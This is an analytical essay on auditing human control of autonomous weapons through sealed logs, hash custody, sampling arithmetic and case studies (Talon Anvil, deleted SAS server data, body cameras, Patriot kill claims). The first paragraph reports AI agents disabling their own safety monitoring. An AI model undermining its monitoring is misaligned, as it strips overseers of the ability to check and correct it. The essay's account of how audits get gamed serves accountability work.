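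If the weapon's own software writes the log, a fault or a deliberate change in that software can corrupt both the attack and the record of it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks. Much of this risk would be removed if the glass box had its own power supply, clock and storage, and the weapon's software could write to it only through a narrow channel.

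### Drawing the sample

An international body could not watch the recordings of thousands of engagements, but it might not have to. Suppose a fraction f of the records is defective, meaning that an examiner who opened one could show that it broke a rule: the hash doesn't match, no commander's code is present, or the launch came before the order. A record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − f. If the examiners draw n records, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one defective record is

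1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 5% and n = 59, this comes to about 95%. The formula treats each draw as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the total. If a unit had only 200 engagements, 10 of them defective, a random sample of 59 would include at least one defective engagement about 97% of the time.

| Share of records that are defective | Random records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
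|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of records needed is roughly three divided by f, almost regardless of how many engagements the force has fought. This makes auditing a large force practical if violations are common, but it offers little protection against rare ones. A force could falsify one record in a thousand, perhaps the worst attack of the year, and expect a sample of 59 to miss it about 94% of the time. For such cases, the body would have to rely on complaints to choose which records to check.

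The calculation also assumes that examiners recognise every defect they see. In a different test with altered software records, Dai and colleagues found that the AI examiner they judged best noticed only about half of the alterations when it had nothing to compare the records with. If weapons examiners did no better, a 5% defect rate would look like 2.5%, and the chance of finding a defect in a sample of 59 records would drop from 95% to about 78%. Restoring the 95% chance would require examining 119 records. Comparing hashes and times is mechanical, so examiners should miss few defects of that type. They may miss more when they have to judge from a video whether the commander could see the children beside the road.

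All of this fails when the unit chooses the sample. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 records are defective. A random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including a defective record, but the unit can reduce that chance to zero by choosing all 59 from the 950 sound ones. Asking for more records hardly helps, since the unit could supply up to 950 without including a defective one. It doesn't need to know exactly which records are defective to bias the sample. A staff officer can do so fairly well by leaving out the nights people remember as chaotic.

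Hashes protect the draw if the state deposits them for all its records before the body picks its 59, and if the state cannot predict or influence which records are picked. The state cannot then repair a bad record, because the repaired version would not match its hash. It can still report that the file has been lost, so the body should count a missing file as defective, much as Nayak and colleagues give a low score wherever public evidence is missing.

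Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, presents a quota of random inspections only as a possible addition to inquiries into suspicious events. Based on the arithmetic, the quota should probably be a core part of the scheme. Inquiries that follow complaints will probably find more violations per record, but they miss the engagements that nobody complained about, which a human-control metric is also supposed to cover.

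A government might also overstate what a clean sample proves. Finding no defects in 59 random records rules out a defect rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, but a log of 10,000 engagements could still contain nearly 500 defective records. Zhao points out that one proven exception refutes the claim that a person approved every action, while confirming the claim requires evidence that covers every action.

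### Who should hold the hashes

Most of the protection comes from where the hashes are kept, and the person who keeps them can be different from the person who keeps the records. If the unit holds both, it can change a record and replace the hash to match. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023), which deals with logs on robots, accepts that nobody can prevent an insider with full access from tampering and aims only to make the tampering noticeable. It also warns that sending logs to another computer may just move the problem to that computer. The protection then depends on whether the people who run the second computer answer to the same boss as the unit.

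The simplest alternative would be an inspector general, an official who investigates a ministry's forces from outside the chain of command. He already has clearance to see secret footage and can interview the operator within days, while an international examiner may wait a year and find that the operator has left the army. But he works for the same government as the unit, and a minister who wants to hide an embarrassing strike may have influence over both the inspector and the unit.

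| Who holds the hashes | Changes that an audit could expose | What could still escape | Who might trust the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | Accidental damage and clumsy tampering | A careful rewrite by the unit | The unit's own command, at best |
| An inspector general | Changes by the unit after it deposits the hash | A rewrite that the ministry orders in both places | The government and perhaps its parliament |
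| An outside body | Changes by the unit or the ministry after the deposit | False data that the box had already sealed | Other states, if they trust the body |

A state could use both an inspector general and an outside body. The unit would send its full records to the inspector general every day and the hashes to the outside body at the same time. The inspector general could then investigate quickly, and the outside body could later confirm that he was working from the original files. Outside custodians also need checking, since one of them could corrupt its archive. To check their own second log, Dai and colleagues retrieved the AI provider's separate copies of all 708 exchanges in one set of runs, and every copy matched. For weapons, an ally that took part in an operation might hold a comparable copy of some messages, but for most attacks no ally would hold one.

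Armies will object that the records contain secrets. The video shows how well the drone can see, the commands show tactics, and revealing the location of a control station may get its crew killed. Altmann replies that nobody outside needs the video during the fighting. The state keeps the data and gives the outside body only hashes, which cannot be used to reconstruct it. The state hands over the originals only once they no longer matter to the conflict. Altmann adds that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small.

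The delay protects information that goes out of date, such as a launcher's position, which is worthless to the enemy once the launcher has moved. Altmann's reply is too optimistic about information that stays sensitive for longer. The resolution of a camera, the identity of an informant or a weakness in the targeting software can stay sensitive for years, and in a long war a tactic may still be in use after twelve months.

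Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief who broke into the archive would find only gibberish, but their identifiers include the time of each order to fire. A thief could count the attacks and see when they took place, and could work out which consoles were busiest if the archive linked identifiers to consoles. A hash of something short is also vulnerable. If a force has 200 commanders, anyone with the list of identity codes can hash all 200 and see which one matches. Designers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it, and they could encrypt the times until an inquiry needs them.

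Gubrud and Altmann hoped that a state could reveal selected details of an attack to an inquiry. A single hash over the entire record makes this difficult, because blurring even one face changes the file so that it no longer matches the hash. The console could instead hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, then hash the list of those hashes. The state could later hand over the commands with only the hashes of the other parts, and examiners could still confirm that the commands belonged to the sealed record. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, also draws on cryptographic methods that let someone remove sensitive data from a sealed file without preventing others from verifying it. However, a state that may withhold parts of a record will withhold the damaging parts first.

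Altmann considers political will the main obstacle, and the record supports him. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) argues that arms-control verification has depended on mutual trust and on both sides feeling highly vulnerable, and that the period when this held, from the late Cold War to the end of post-Soviet optimism, is over. No treaty yet exists under which an outside body could collect hashes. The president of the November 2026 conference told AFP that the next two years should settle which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, according to The New Indian Express. Checking compliance would come later, if at all. In the meantime, Altmann suggests that states could use the scheme voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary that would hold the hashes and vouch for a recording when asked. A government falsely accused of an unlawful strike would have good reason to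 use such an intermediary, but it could also stay silent about strikes for which the accusation was true.

### What a crashed drone can add

Every record described so far comes from equipment that the attacking state installed. Its enemy can sometimes also examine wrecked drones, which the state never meant to hand over, because armies that use drones in large numbers lose many of them. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes using the wrecks to check whether a drone was operating autonomously.

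Investigators may recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from a downed drone, and they can trace its parts. An apparent lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that the drone operated alone. In Kallenborn's view, the lack of a chip suited to AI software is strong evidence that it could not have chosen targets autonomously. Finding such a chip is much weaker evidence that it could, since a drone may use one to steer towards a target that a person chose. Kallenborn would combine the wreckage with intercepted orders and with battlefield sensor data showing, for example, reactions too fast for a human or hundreds of drones adapting together to events.

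He acknowledges the method's limits. Military drones often lack the familiar parts and software of commercial ones, and they may encrypt their data or destroy themselves to keep investigators out. The wrecks are also a poor sample for an auditor. Investigators most need to examine the attacks that killed people, but a one-way drone that hits its target usually leaves little to examine, so they see more of the drones that missed or were shot down.

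Forensics is also better at establishing what a drone could do than who decided on a particular attack. A drone with both a radio receiver and an AI chip could attack under human control one day and autonomously the next. A sealed log is meant to show which happened in each attack, so the two methods complement each other. If a reusable drone crashed in enemy territory with its glass box intact, its captors would have reasons to lie about what they found, but they could not invent an identifier that matched one in the international body's archive. If the identifier in the box had no match, investigators would have to find out whether the captors had planted it or the attacking state had never deposited it.

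## Leaving events out of the record

An auditor has no hash to check for an engagement that nobody recorded. A unit can therefore improve its figures without altering any entries, by controlling which events the equipment records or which files are kept. People who worked with an American strike cell in Syria have described several ways of doing this.

### The cameras of Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil was a secret cell, run by commandos from the US Army's Delta Force, that chose targets for air strikes on the Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. It sometimes had fewer than 20 members, working in three shifts. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti described its methods in *The New York Times* in December 2021. Their main sources were four current and former military officials who had dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes and spoke anonymously.

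The military stores all the footage from its strikes, but Talon Anvil began directing drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, according to a former Air Force intelligence officer and a former member of the task force that ran the cell. Drone crews are trained to keep the camera on the target so that the military can assess the damage. Another Air Force officer, who had reviewed dozens of the task force's strikes in which civilians had reportedly died, often saw the picture jerk away at the key moment, as if a gust had hit the aircraft. He came to believe that the movements were deliberate only after seeing them repeatedly.

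Two former task force members said that from early 2017 Talon Anvil also claimed self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. Most of the restrictions meant to protect civilians applied to offensive strikes, and far fewer applied to strikes in defence of allied troops under imminent threat. The classified rules warned against using self-defence to get around the stricter rules. One former member said the cell reasoned that if it could hit a certain type of target at the front, it could hit the same type 100 miles away, because that target might reach the front one day.

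The former intelligence officer added that the cell pushed analysts to say they saw weapons or other evidence that would justify a strike. If an analyst didn't see any, the cell asked for a different analyst.

The newspaper quotes denials about the strikes but none about the cameras. Several current and former senior Special Operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes or disregard for civilians. A senior military official who knew the task force conceded that "imminent threat" was a very subjective standard and had sometimes led to bad strikes, but said that these were rare and that people who showed poor judgment lost their posts. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the offensive in 2016 and 2017, strongly denied failing to take civilian casualties seriously.

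If the former personnel are right, each practice could leave a record with no false entries. Every frame of the video would be genuine and its hash would match, but the seconds that mattered would be missing, which makes this selective logging. The strike log would correctly give the time, the coordinates and the legal basis that the cell had claimed. It is harder to say whether that claim was untrue, because a standard as loose as "imminent" leaves room to reclassify a strike without plainly lying.

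Replacing analysts is the subtlest of these practices because everyone involved may be sincere. Suppose each analyst has a 10% chance of mistaking a shovel for a rifle. If the cell asks up to three analysts and stops when one reports a weapon, the chance of a mistaken report is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, assuming the analysts err independently. People who watch the same blurred video tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably lie between 10% and 27%. If the log kept every answer, and not just the final honest sighting, an auditor could count the strikes in which the first analyst saw no weapon.

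Air Force lawyers also suspected the same task force of embellishing its self-defence justifications, and kept a spreadsheet comparing them with drone footage. An officer who viewed the data said the task force appeared to be adding details, such as a man with a gun, that were not visible in the video. On 18 March 2019, an American jet dropped three bombs on a crowd at Baghuz in eastern Syria, and the attack was recorded in the strike log as self-defence. A task force officer said the officer who ordered the strike had looked at video from a standard-definition drone and had seen no civilians. But a second drone was filming the same ground in high definition for the operations centre in Qatar. Three people who had viewed that footage told The New York Times that it showed two or three armed men near a crowd and no fighting that seemed to justify the bombs.

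When somebody else's camera is overhead, reporting an invented gunman is therefore riskier for a unit than having footage go missing. Gene Tate, who examined the strike for the Pentagon's inspector general, obtained video from several drones but could not locate the footage from the one the task force had used. He also received copies of the task force's casualty report from two headquarters, and only one contained a legal opinion that the strike may have violated the law of armed conflict. This was the paper equivalent of a forked log, and he could spot it only because two offices held copies.

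General Michael Garrett reviewed the Baghuz strike, and the Pentagon released his findings in May 2022. He concluded that the commander who ordered the strike had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war, and that the failures in reporting it were not an attempt to conceal it. His findings do not cover how Talon Anvil handled cameras and analysts over the preceding years.

### A server at a British headquarters

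A unit can record an event and later delete the file. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, a British public inquiry, is examining allegations that special forces executed Afghan men and children during raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013. Some of the relevant data was on ITS1, a server at special forces headquarters. The BBC reported that a special forces contractor permanently erased files from it in 2016, while the Royal Military Police were investigating the killings. The police had demanded that special forces preserve all the data. According to Forces News, the Inquiry heard that the police considered the deletion "irreversible" and a "direct disobeyance" of that demand, and were then told to "take no action".

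The loss of the data is better established than the reason for it. The Inquiry's chair, Lord Justice Haddon-Cave, said in January 2025 that data was "wiped before the military police could seize and examine it", according to Declassified UK's *SAS 'rogue heroes'* (2025). The Inquiry's counsel described the claim that somebody did this to cover up killings as an allegation. The Independent reported that a military police investigator, Jim Priddin, testified that special forces personnel had been "sheepish" at a 2016 meeting about the system. One SAS witness said he had not known the data was relevant to the allegations, according to Declassified UK.

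The Ministry of Defence had told the Inquiry that no back-ups of ITS1 existed. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025) reports that the Inquiry learned where some were and, with support from the Defence Serious Crime Command, seized them from special forces premises on drives containing terabytes of data. The BBC reported that the back-ups are believed to predate the erasure. The Inquiry's specialists made a secure master copy and a working copy of a drive, then had to find suitable computers and vetted staff before anyone could examine the contents. The *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* reports that the technical examination was still going on.

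If an outside body had held a hash of every file on ITS1, it could have proved that files were missing, but it could not have restored them. The Inquiry may be able to read the lost data only because somebody had copied it and the Inquiry, which is led by a judge, could obtain the drives. The copies were kept on special forces premises, where the people who lost the originals might have lost them too. It would have been safer to lodge full copies with an inspector general every day.

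A relevant record can also be hard to find among too many others. Barker (2026) reports in *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* that in September 2026 the ministry revealed a further 97 million documents, of which it thought about 1,200, or roughly one in 81,000, might be relevant. The ministry apologised for the delay in explaining the disclosure, and the Inquiry's outcome may still be years away.

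Public hearings on the military police investigations began in October 2026. Overton (2026), in *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*, reports one investigator's allegation that senior officers prevented the examination of key evidence. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable, had already criticised the main investigation for its record-keeping and for missing chances to secure evidence. His conclusions are not yet final, but if he is right about the missed chances, some of the record was lost because nobody collected it in time, and a recorder cannot fix that.

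### When the officer holds the switch

Police body cameras offer some experimental evidence on what happens when people decide when to record. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, analysed ten randomized trials involving 2,122 officers in eight police departments. The researchers randomly assigned 4,915 shifts to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left the car, and to tell people they were recording. Exceptions, such as meetings with informants, were agreed beforehand.

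On average the cameras made no difference to the use of force, and a companion paper by the same team, *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, reported more assaults on the police. But many officers had not followed the instructions. When the researchers grouped the sites by how much discretion officers had used, they found opposite effects on the use of force, which had cancelled out in the average.

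| What officers did | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with shifts without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recording rules on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, and left cameras off on the other shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Ignored the rules on both kinds of shift | 4 | No detectable difference |

Ariel and colleagues speculate that officers with a choice switched on the camera when an encounter was already turning violent, and that doing so at a tense moment provoked the suspect further. They planned the comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern found afterwards. Still, three sites is a small sample, and although shifts were randomly assigned to have cameras, sites were not randomly assigned to allow discretion. Departments that kept their officers to the rules may have differed in other ways, such as having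 stricter sergeants.

The figures for force were also self-reported, because they came from the officers' own logs. An officer who knows that video exists may report a struggle he would otherwise have left out, which could account for part of the 71% rise. It would not explain the 37% fall, since fuller reporting at those sites would have raised the figure. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of body cameras in 2020 and found no consistent effect on the use of force overall. They did find some evidence that limiting officers' discretion over recording may reduce the use of force.

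The cameras' effects on police use of force may not apply to soldiers who launch missiles at a distance, because those soldiers do not face a suspect who can see the camera. The evidence on how often people broke a recording rule they had accepted does apply. Officers failed to comply in some way at seven of the ten sites, even though their departments had volunteered for the research and, as far as the paper shows, their promotions did not depend on the footage.

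### What 460 perfect records prove

Suppose a force releases 500 munitions in a month, one per engagement. Its log contains 460 engagements, each with a named approver, so the force reports an approval rate of 100%. The true rate could be anywhere from 92% (460 out of 500), if none of the 40 missing engagements had approval, to 100%, if all of them did. The guaranteed rate is the minimum, 92%.

guaranteed rate = approved engagements in the log ÷ all engagements

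The guaranteed rate removes the reward for leaving bad cases out. If a unit carries out 500 attacks, 25 of them without approval, a complete log gives it a rate of 95%. If the unit leaves out those 25, its reported rate rises to 475 out of 475, or 100%, but its guaranteed rate stays at 475 out of 500, or 95%. If it also loses records of approved attacks, the guaranteed rate falls further.

The calculation is harder when attacks use several munitions. If the log contains 230 engagements, all approved, that used two munitions each, it accounts for 460 of the 500 munitions. The force could have used the other 40 in a single barrage or in 40 separate attacks. In the worst case there were 270 engagements, and the guaranteed rate is 230 out of 270, or about 85%. The 40 missing munitions now lower the guaranteed rate by almost twice as many percentage points as before.

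All of this depends on knowing that there were 500 releases. If the unit supplies that number, the guaranteed rate still relies on self-reporting, even though a machine keeps the log.

### Finding the missing forty

Designers can first remove the need for anyone to switch on the recording. The glass box that Gubrud and Altmann proposed detects a launch and stores its data automatically. To capture the decision as well as the shot, the equipment would have to record continuously and keep the preceding minutes whenever a weapon fired. A crew could still disconnect the box or use a weapon that never had one, such as a grenade carried by a commercial drone.

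A release trigger also would not have stopped what the former personnel describe at Talon Anvil. The equipment would have saved the video on time, but it would have shown a field next to the target. The record would also need to include the camera's direction and zoom, so that a computer could work out whether the point of impact was in the frame. An auditor could then treat a strike with no view of the impact as incompletely recorded, though in some of these cases clouds or smoke would have blocked the view without anyone intending to hide the strike.

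Serial numbers can reveal some missing records. If the equipment numbers each engagement and an auditor finds 211, 212, 213 and 215, somebody has to explain 214. This works only if the number advances whenever the weapon fires, even if no complete record follows. A recorder that is switched off issues no number, so an attack it misses leaves no gap. There is also no gap if someone cuts entries off the end, which a hash chain would not reveal either, or if a unit replaces a recorder and the new one starts again from 1. To detect either, the auditor would need a list of the recorders in service and the last number from each. Some gaps will be legitimate, for instance after a test. If the unit may mark such numbers "void", the auditor has to check them, because the unit could also void the number of a doubtful attack.

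Munitions can be counted without relying on the recorder. A unit starts the month with 620 missiles, receives 180 and ends with 290, so 510 have left its stock. The depot confirms that it took back 10 faulty ones, which leaves 500 to compare with the 460 in the log. To hide the difference of 40, the unit would have to falsify its stock figures to agree with the depot's, and the depot's storekeepers have no stake in the approval rate. Accountants do the same when they compare a shop's till with its deliveries.

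The comparison should use each missile's serial number where possible, because places and times may not match. Khan (2021) and other reporters at *The New York Times* compared American strike logs from Iraq and Syria with the sites they visited. In many cases the logged coordinates were more than 500 yards from the actual impact, and in one case as much as five miles away. An officer who assessed claims of civilian deaths wrote that the logs "shouldn't be used to identify strikes". A military spokesman said the logs had since become more accurate.

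Stock counts can be gamed through write-offs. If a unit reports that 40 missiles burned in a warehouse fire, the books balance at 460. An inspector can ask to see the wreckage, but in a war he may have to take somebody's word for it. The method is also much weaker for guns, whose crews fire thousands of rounds, and it cannot work for lasers, which have no munitions to count. One-way drones create the opposite problem. Jamming may bring down 40 of the 500 before they reach a target, so they leave the stock without attacking anyone. The 460 logs could then be complete, and the guaranteed rate of 92% would be unfair to the force.

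### Who pays for a missing record

An accurate count of missing records is useful only if there is a rule for interpreting them. In the assessments that Khan obtained, a missing record tended to help the military. Assessors rejected more than 1,100 of some 1,300 reports of civilian deaths as not credible, often because no log showed a strike at that time and place. They rejected others because the video showed no bodies, although the footage was often too short to establish whether anyone had died.

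The body-camera trials used the opposite rule. The cameras automatically logged how much they had recorded, and the researchers counted a camera shift with no footage as a breach, reasoning that no officer gets through a shift without meeting the public. They did not need to know why the footage was missing. The same rule for weapons would count every release without a complete record as an engagement without approval, as the guaranteed rate does.

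Commanders would reasonably object that equipment breaks. If recorders fail in 3% of engagements, a force with faultless control scores 97%. Some commanders would rather do without a recorder than risk the weapon failing, as American commanders did with Patriot data recorders in 1991. A designer could prevent the weapon from firing unless its recorder worked, but then a dead recorder battery could leave soldiers defenceless, so armies would insist on an override. Counting each use of the override as a missing record would at least keep it from becoming routine.

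Excusing the 3% would let a unit hide some attacks. With 500 engagements a month, a unit whose equipment worked perfectly could leave out its 15 worst attacks. A better test is whether the missing records are spread as chance would spread them. Suppose 20 of the 500 records are missing, or 4%, and civilians have complained about 50 of the attacks. If the failures had nothing to do with the complaints, about two of the 50 should lack a record. Ten would be very hard to explain by chance. The Air Force officer who noticed the jerking cameras was applying a rough version of this test when he stopped believing that gusts were the cause.

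Jamming makes the test less reliable because it is heaviest where the fighting is heaviest. Civilians are also more likely to die there, so an honest force could show the same pattern. The auditor would have to compare attacks in the same area on the same days, and there may be too few of them to prove anything. The enemy would also gain some influence over the score, since each link it jams could leave the force missing a record.

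A force could reasonably ask for a separate category for records lost to jamming if someone outside the unit confirmed the jamming, for example from the logs of nearby aircraft. Without that confirmation, units would be able to misuse the label "lost to jamming", as "self-defence" was reportedly misused in Syria. The force could publish both ends of the range, 92% and 100% in the first example, along with the number of records in the disputed category. A government that publishes only the 100% is asking the public to assume that all 40 missing engagements had approval.

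## When an accurate log measures the wrong thing

Suppose the force finds all 40 missing records, so its log covers every engagement, and suppose nobody has altered an entry. The log can still mislead people who take its entries to mean more than the equipment measured. This happened with the American Patriot missile system in the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's computer recorded "probable kills" of Iraqi missiles that went on to explode on the ground.

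### What counted as a "probable kill"

About 80 of Iraq's modified Scud missiles reached Israel or Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries engaged roughly 44 to 47 of them. The US Army had developed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop short-range missiles. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, which made them fall faster than the Soviet missiles Patriot's designers expected. They also tended to break up as they fell, so Patriot's radar had to pick out the warhead from a stream of debris.

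Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, explain that each Patriot missile carried a small radar that set off the warhead when it sensed the target. If the radar sensed nothing, the missile destroyed itself after a set delay. A symbol appeared on the operator's panel when the missile's signal cut off at the expected moment, but this did not establish that the missile had been near its target.

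The computer's "probable kill" had the same weakness. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the system could determine only that the missile had detonated near where the computer calculated the target should be. The Army said a Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying its warhead. But the computer would still record a probable kill if the fuse went off at up to six times that distance. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that the warhead worked like a shotgun, whose pellets thin out with the square of the distance. By that rule, at six times the distance only about one thirty-sixth as many pellets would hit the target.

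The committee found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war, or about 71, went after debris or false targets rather than warheads. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* gives the number fired at false targets as 22 or 24. The radar's software had produced these false targets from stray signals, such as those of American aircraft and airport radars. On 18 January 1991, a battery near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia received credit for the first successful interception of a Scud. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, announced it that day, although Iraq's first missile attack on the area came two days later.

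### How 100% became 9%

Schwarzkopf once gave Patriot's record as 33 out of 33, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* recounts that on 15 February, President George Bush told factory workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. According to the House committee, the official success rate fell from 100% during the war to 96% in testimony to Congress, then to 80%, 70% and finally 52%. The Army had high confidence in only 25%.

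These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) explains that the Army counted an "intercept" whenever a Patriot came within lethal range of a Scud and the Patriot's fuse went off, whether or not the Scud survived. In Slate's view, officers who used this definition were "manipulating the fine print" rather than lying. The 52% refers to destroyed or disabled warheads. Sullivan and colleagues give a final official rate of 59%, which also includes four Scuds that Patriots had supposedly pushed off course or weakened.

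The 70% figure rested mainly on two documents. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described both as weak. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. In several cases, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In others, the notes of a call recorded that a Scud had veered away, but the spreadsheet listed its warhead as destroyed. The official responsible for the spreadsheet was not surprised, because he had meant it to inform his colleagues about the war, not to measure the Patriot's performance.

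The other document was a draft report on ground damage, which covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. A single engineer did the fieldwork in 24 days and always reached the sites days or weeks after impact, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. The report counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone had found warhead damage on the ground, but some units never looked for any. A Scud that exploded unseen in the desert therefore counted as a Patriot success. In an analysis for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Hildreth (1992) estimated that about a fifth of the warheads the Army claimed to have destroyed could have been heading for open or thinly populated land.

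The Army's deputy project manager told auditors that even "high confidence" meant only more confidence than in other engagements. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), which has the same main title as Davis's testimony, found strong evidence of success in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as tracking data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is the share of engagements with strong evidence, so the true success rate may have been higher or lower.

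The House committee attributed the false reports mainly to the confusion of war, the computer's misleading indicators and the lack of systematic ground searches in Saudi Arabia, and did not blame the crews. It also thought Bush and Schwarzkopf had probably not known their claims were false.

### What the television cameras caught

Israel checked the computer's hit reports sooner. Its teams searched for damage after each attack, and most of the missiles were aimed at the cities around Tel Aviv, where an explosion was easy to notice. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the House committee that on Patriot's first day operating in Israel, batteries reported hits on warheads that then exploded on the ground. Israeli experts concluded that the reported hits meant only that the Patriots had detonated where and when they were supposed to.

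The most disputed evidence came from news crews, who filmed many of the engagements from their hotels. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) analysed 33 attempts to hit a Scud in 18 engagements and found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. Better data was scarce because digital recorders ran in only three of roughly 47 engagements, according to Lewis and Postol.

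News cameras take 30 frames a second, and a Scud at that height travelled about 70 metres between frames. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who disputed the analysis, argued that a hit would therefore look like a miss, because the Scud would have moved past the explosion by the next frame. He was right about the effect, but the error it causes can be no larger than the distance the Scud travelled in one frame. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only when the gap between the Scud and the explosion was at least about three times that distance, and the average gap was about ten times that distance. In Riyadh on 26 January, one gap was nine times that distance, or roughly 630 metres if the Patriot exploded in the Scud's wake. Lewis and Postol compared two distances in the same picture, so they did not need to know exactly how far away the camera was.

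GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that other specialists, in universities, industry and the Army, considered news footage too slow, too flat and too incomplete to establish hits or misses. It added that editors might have spliced some of the tapes. GAO had not done its own technical review of the videos.

Sullivan and his five co-authors, members of a panel appointed by the American Physical Society, examined the method in detail and found the technical objections to it "largely wanting". By then, Lewis and Postol had extended their analysis to as many as 29 engagements and scored 28 of them as failures. The Army's final figures implied only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. Both counts could not be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that the cameras missed. However, the panel had not remeasured the tapes, and one member had reservations about whether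 the bright object in the pictures was always the warhead.

The case for a low success rate is strong, but the tapes do not prove that the rate was zero. They cover 29 engagements, about two-thirds of the total, so some of the successes for which GAO found strong evidence may not have been filmed.

Nobody had to falsify the Patriot's log to produce the inflated rates. The computer could accurately record that a fuse had gone off near a calculated point, and sealing that entry with a hash would have preserved it under the same misleading label. Correcting the rate took evidence from outside the system, such as craters and television footage.

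### What an approval entry leaves open

Early in the war, Patriot's computers also decided when to fire. The Department of Defense says soldiers had no role in those decisions until units switched to a manual mode. A duty roster could still have listed an operator for every launch, and someone could have mistaken it for evidence of human control.

A modern log would contain much more. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing AI agents, calls for a record of each human decision that lists the approver, their authority, the information they were shown, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. Equipment could record all of this correctly for the attack on the truck and still leave the important questions unanswered.

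| What the log contains | What people may conclude | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's credentials | The commander made the decision | His deputy decided, and he only signed |
| A map on his screen with a school marked | He knew about the school | He was looking at the road |
| The software's confidence score, 91% | He understood how reliable the software was | He did not know that it did worse at dusk |
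| A press of the "approve" button | He judged the attack lawful | He assumed that the reviewing officer had checked |
| A working "reject" button | He could have refused | His general had already promised the strike |

Adding more fields to the log would help with some of these problems. An eye tracker could show whether the commander had looked at the school, but he could look at it without noticing it.

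Under Janssen's test, a record can settle a question only if some procedure can recover the true answer from the record alone. A log fails that test if it would look the same whether or not the commander had weighed the danger to the village. Janssen designed the test for findings about events, such as whether someone's authority was valid when they used it, but it applies at least as well to questions about a commander's judgement.

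### Reasons written by software

A log might also include the commander's written reasons. These have always been self-reported, but software can now draft them for him. Suppose the program that flagged the truck writes that the vehicle matches a known launcher, that no civilians have appeared for 12 minutes and that the expected harm is proportionate, and the commander signs the statement. Every fact in it may be correct, but because the software wrote it, it may not give his actual reasons for approving the attack.

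A hurried officer who writes his own reasons may leave signs of haste, such as a sentence copied from last week's strike or the wrong village name. Software can write a fluent, specific paragraph for each of 400 targets, so good prose is no longer evidence that an officer thought about the strike. The software can also repeat its own errors in the justification. If it has mistaken water pipes for rocket tubes, its draft will probably cite the tubes as a reason to attack. Patriot's computer had a similar problem, since it could track a piece of debris as a warhead and then record a probable kill.

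Storing both the draft and the signed version would at least show which words came from the commander. But an unchanged draft may mean he read it closely and agreed, or he never read it. If auditors treated changes as a sign of thought, officers would soon learn to change a few words.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, proposes a better safeguard. The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, and auditors track how often the two disagree. In the truck case, the second officer would watch the raw video without the label "probable rocket carrier" and write down what he saw. His note would still be a self-report, but he could not have copied the software's answer. He would still know that something had prompted the review, and he could protect himself by writing "possible military vehicle" every time.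 The method also takes time that a crew facing an incoming missile does not have.

### Two kinds of truth

An auditor may want to know whether the target of an attack was what the attackers believed it to be, and whether a person exercised judgement in deciding to attack it. An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that investigators have to approach these two questions differently.

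The strike hit a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) identifies one of the dead as Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American humanitarian organisation. According to The Intercept (2021), he had been watched for about eight hours. Evidence from outside the targeting system could establish who he was, but not why the people watching him had taken him for a threat.

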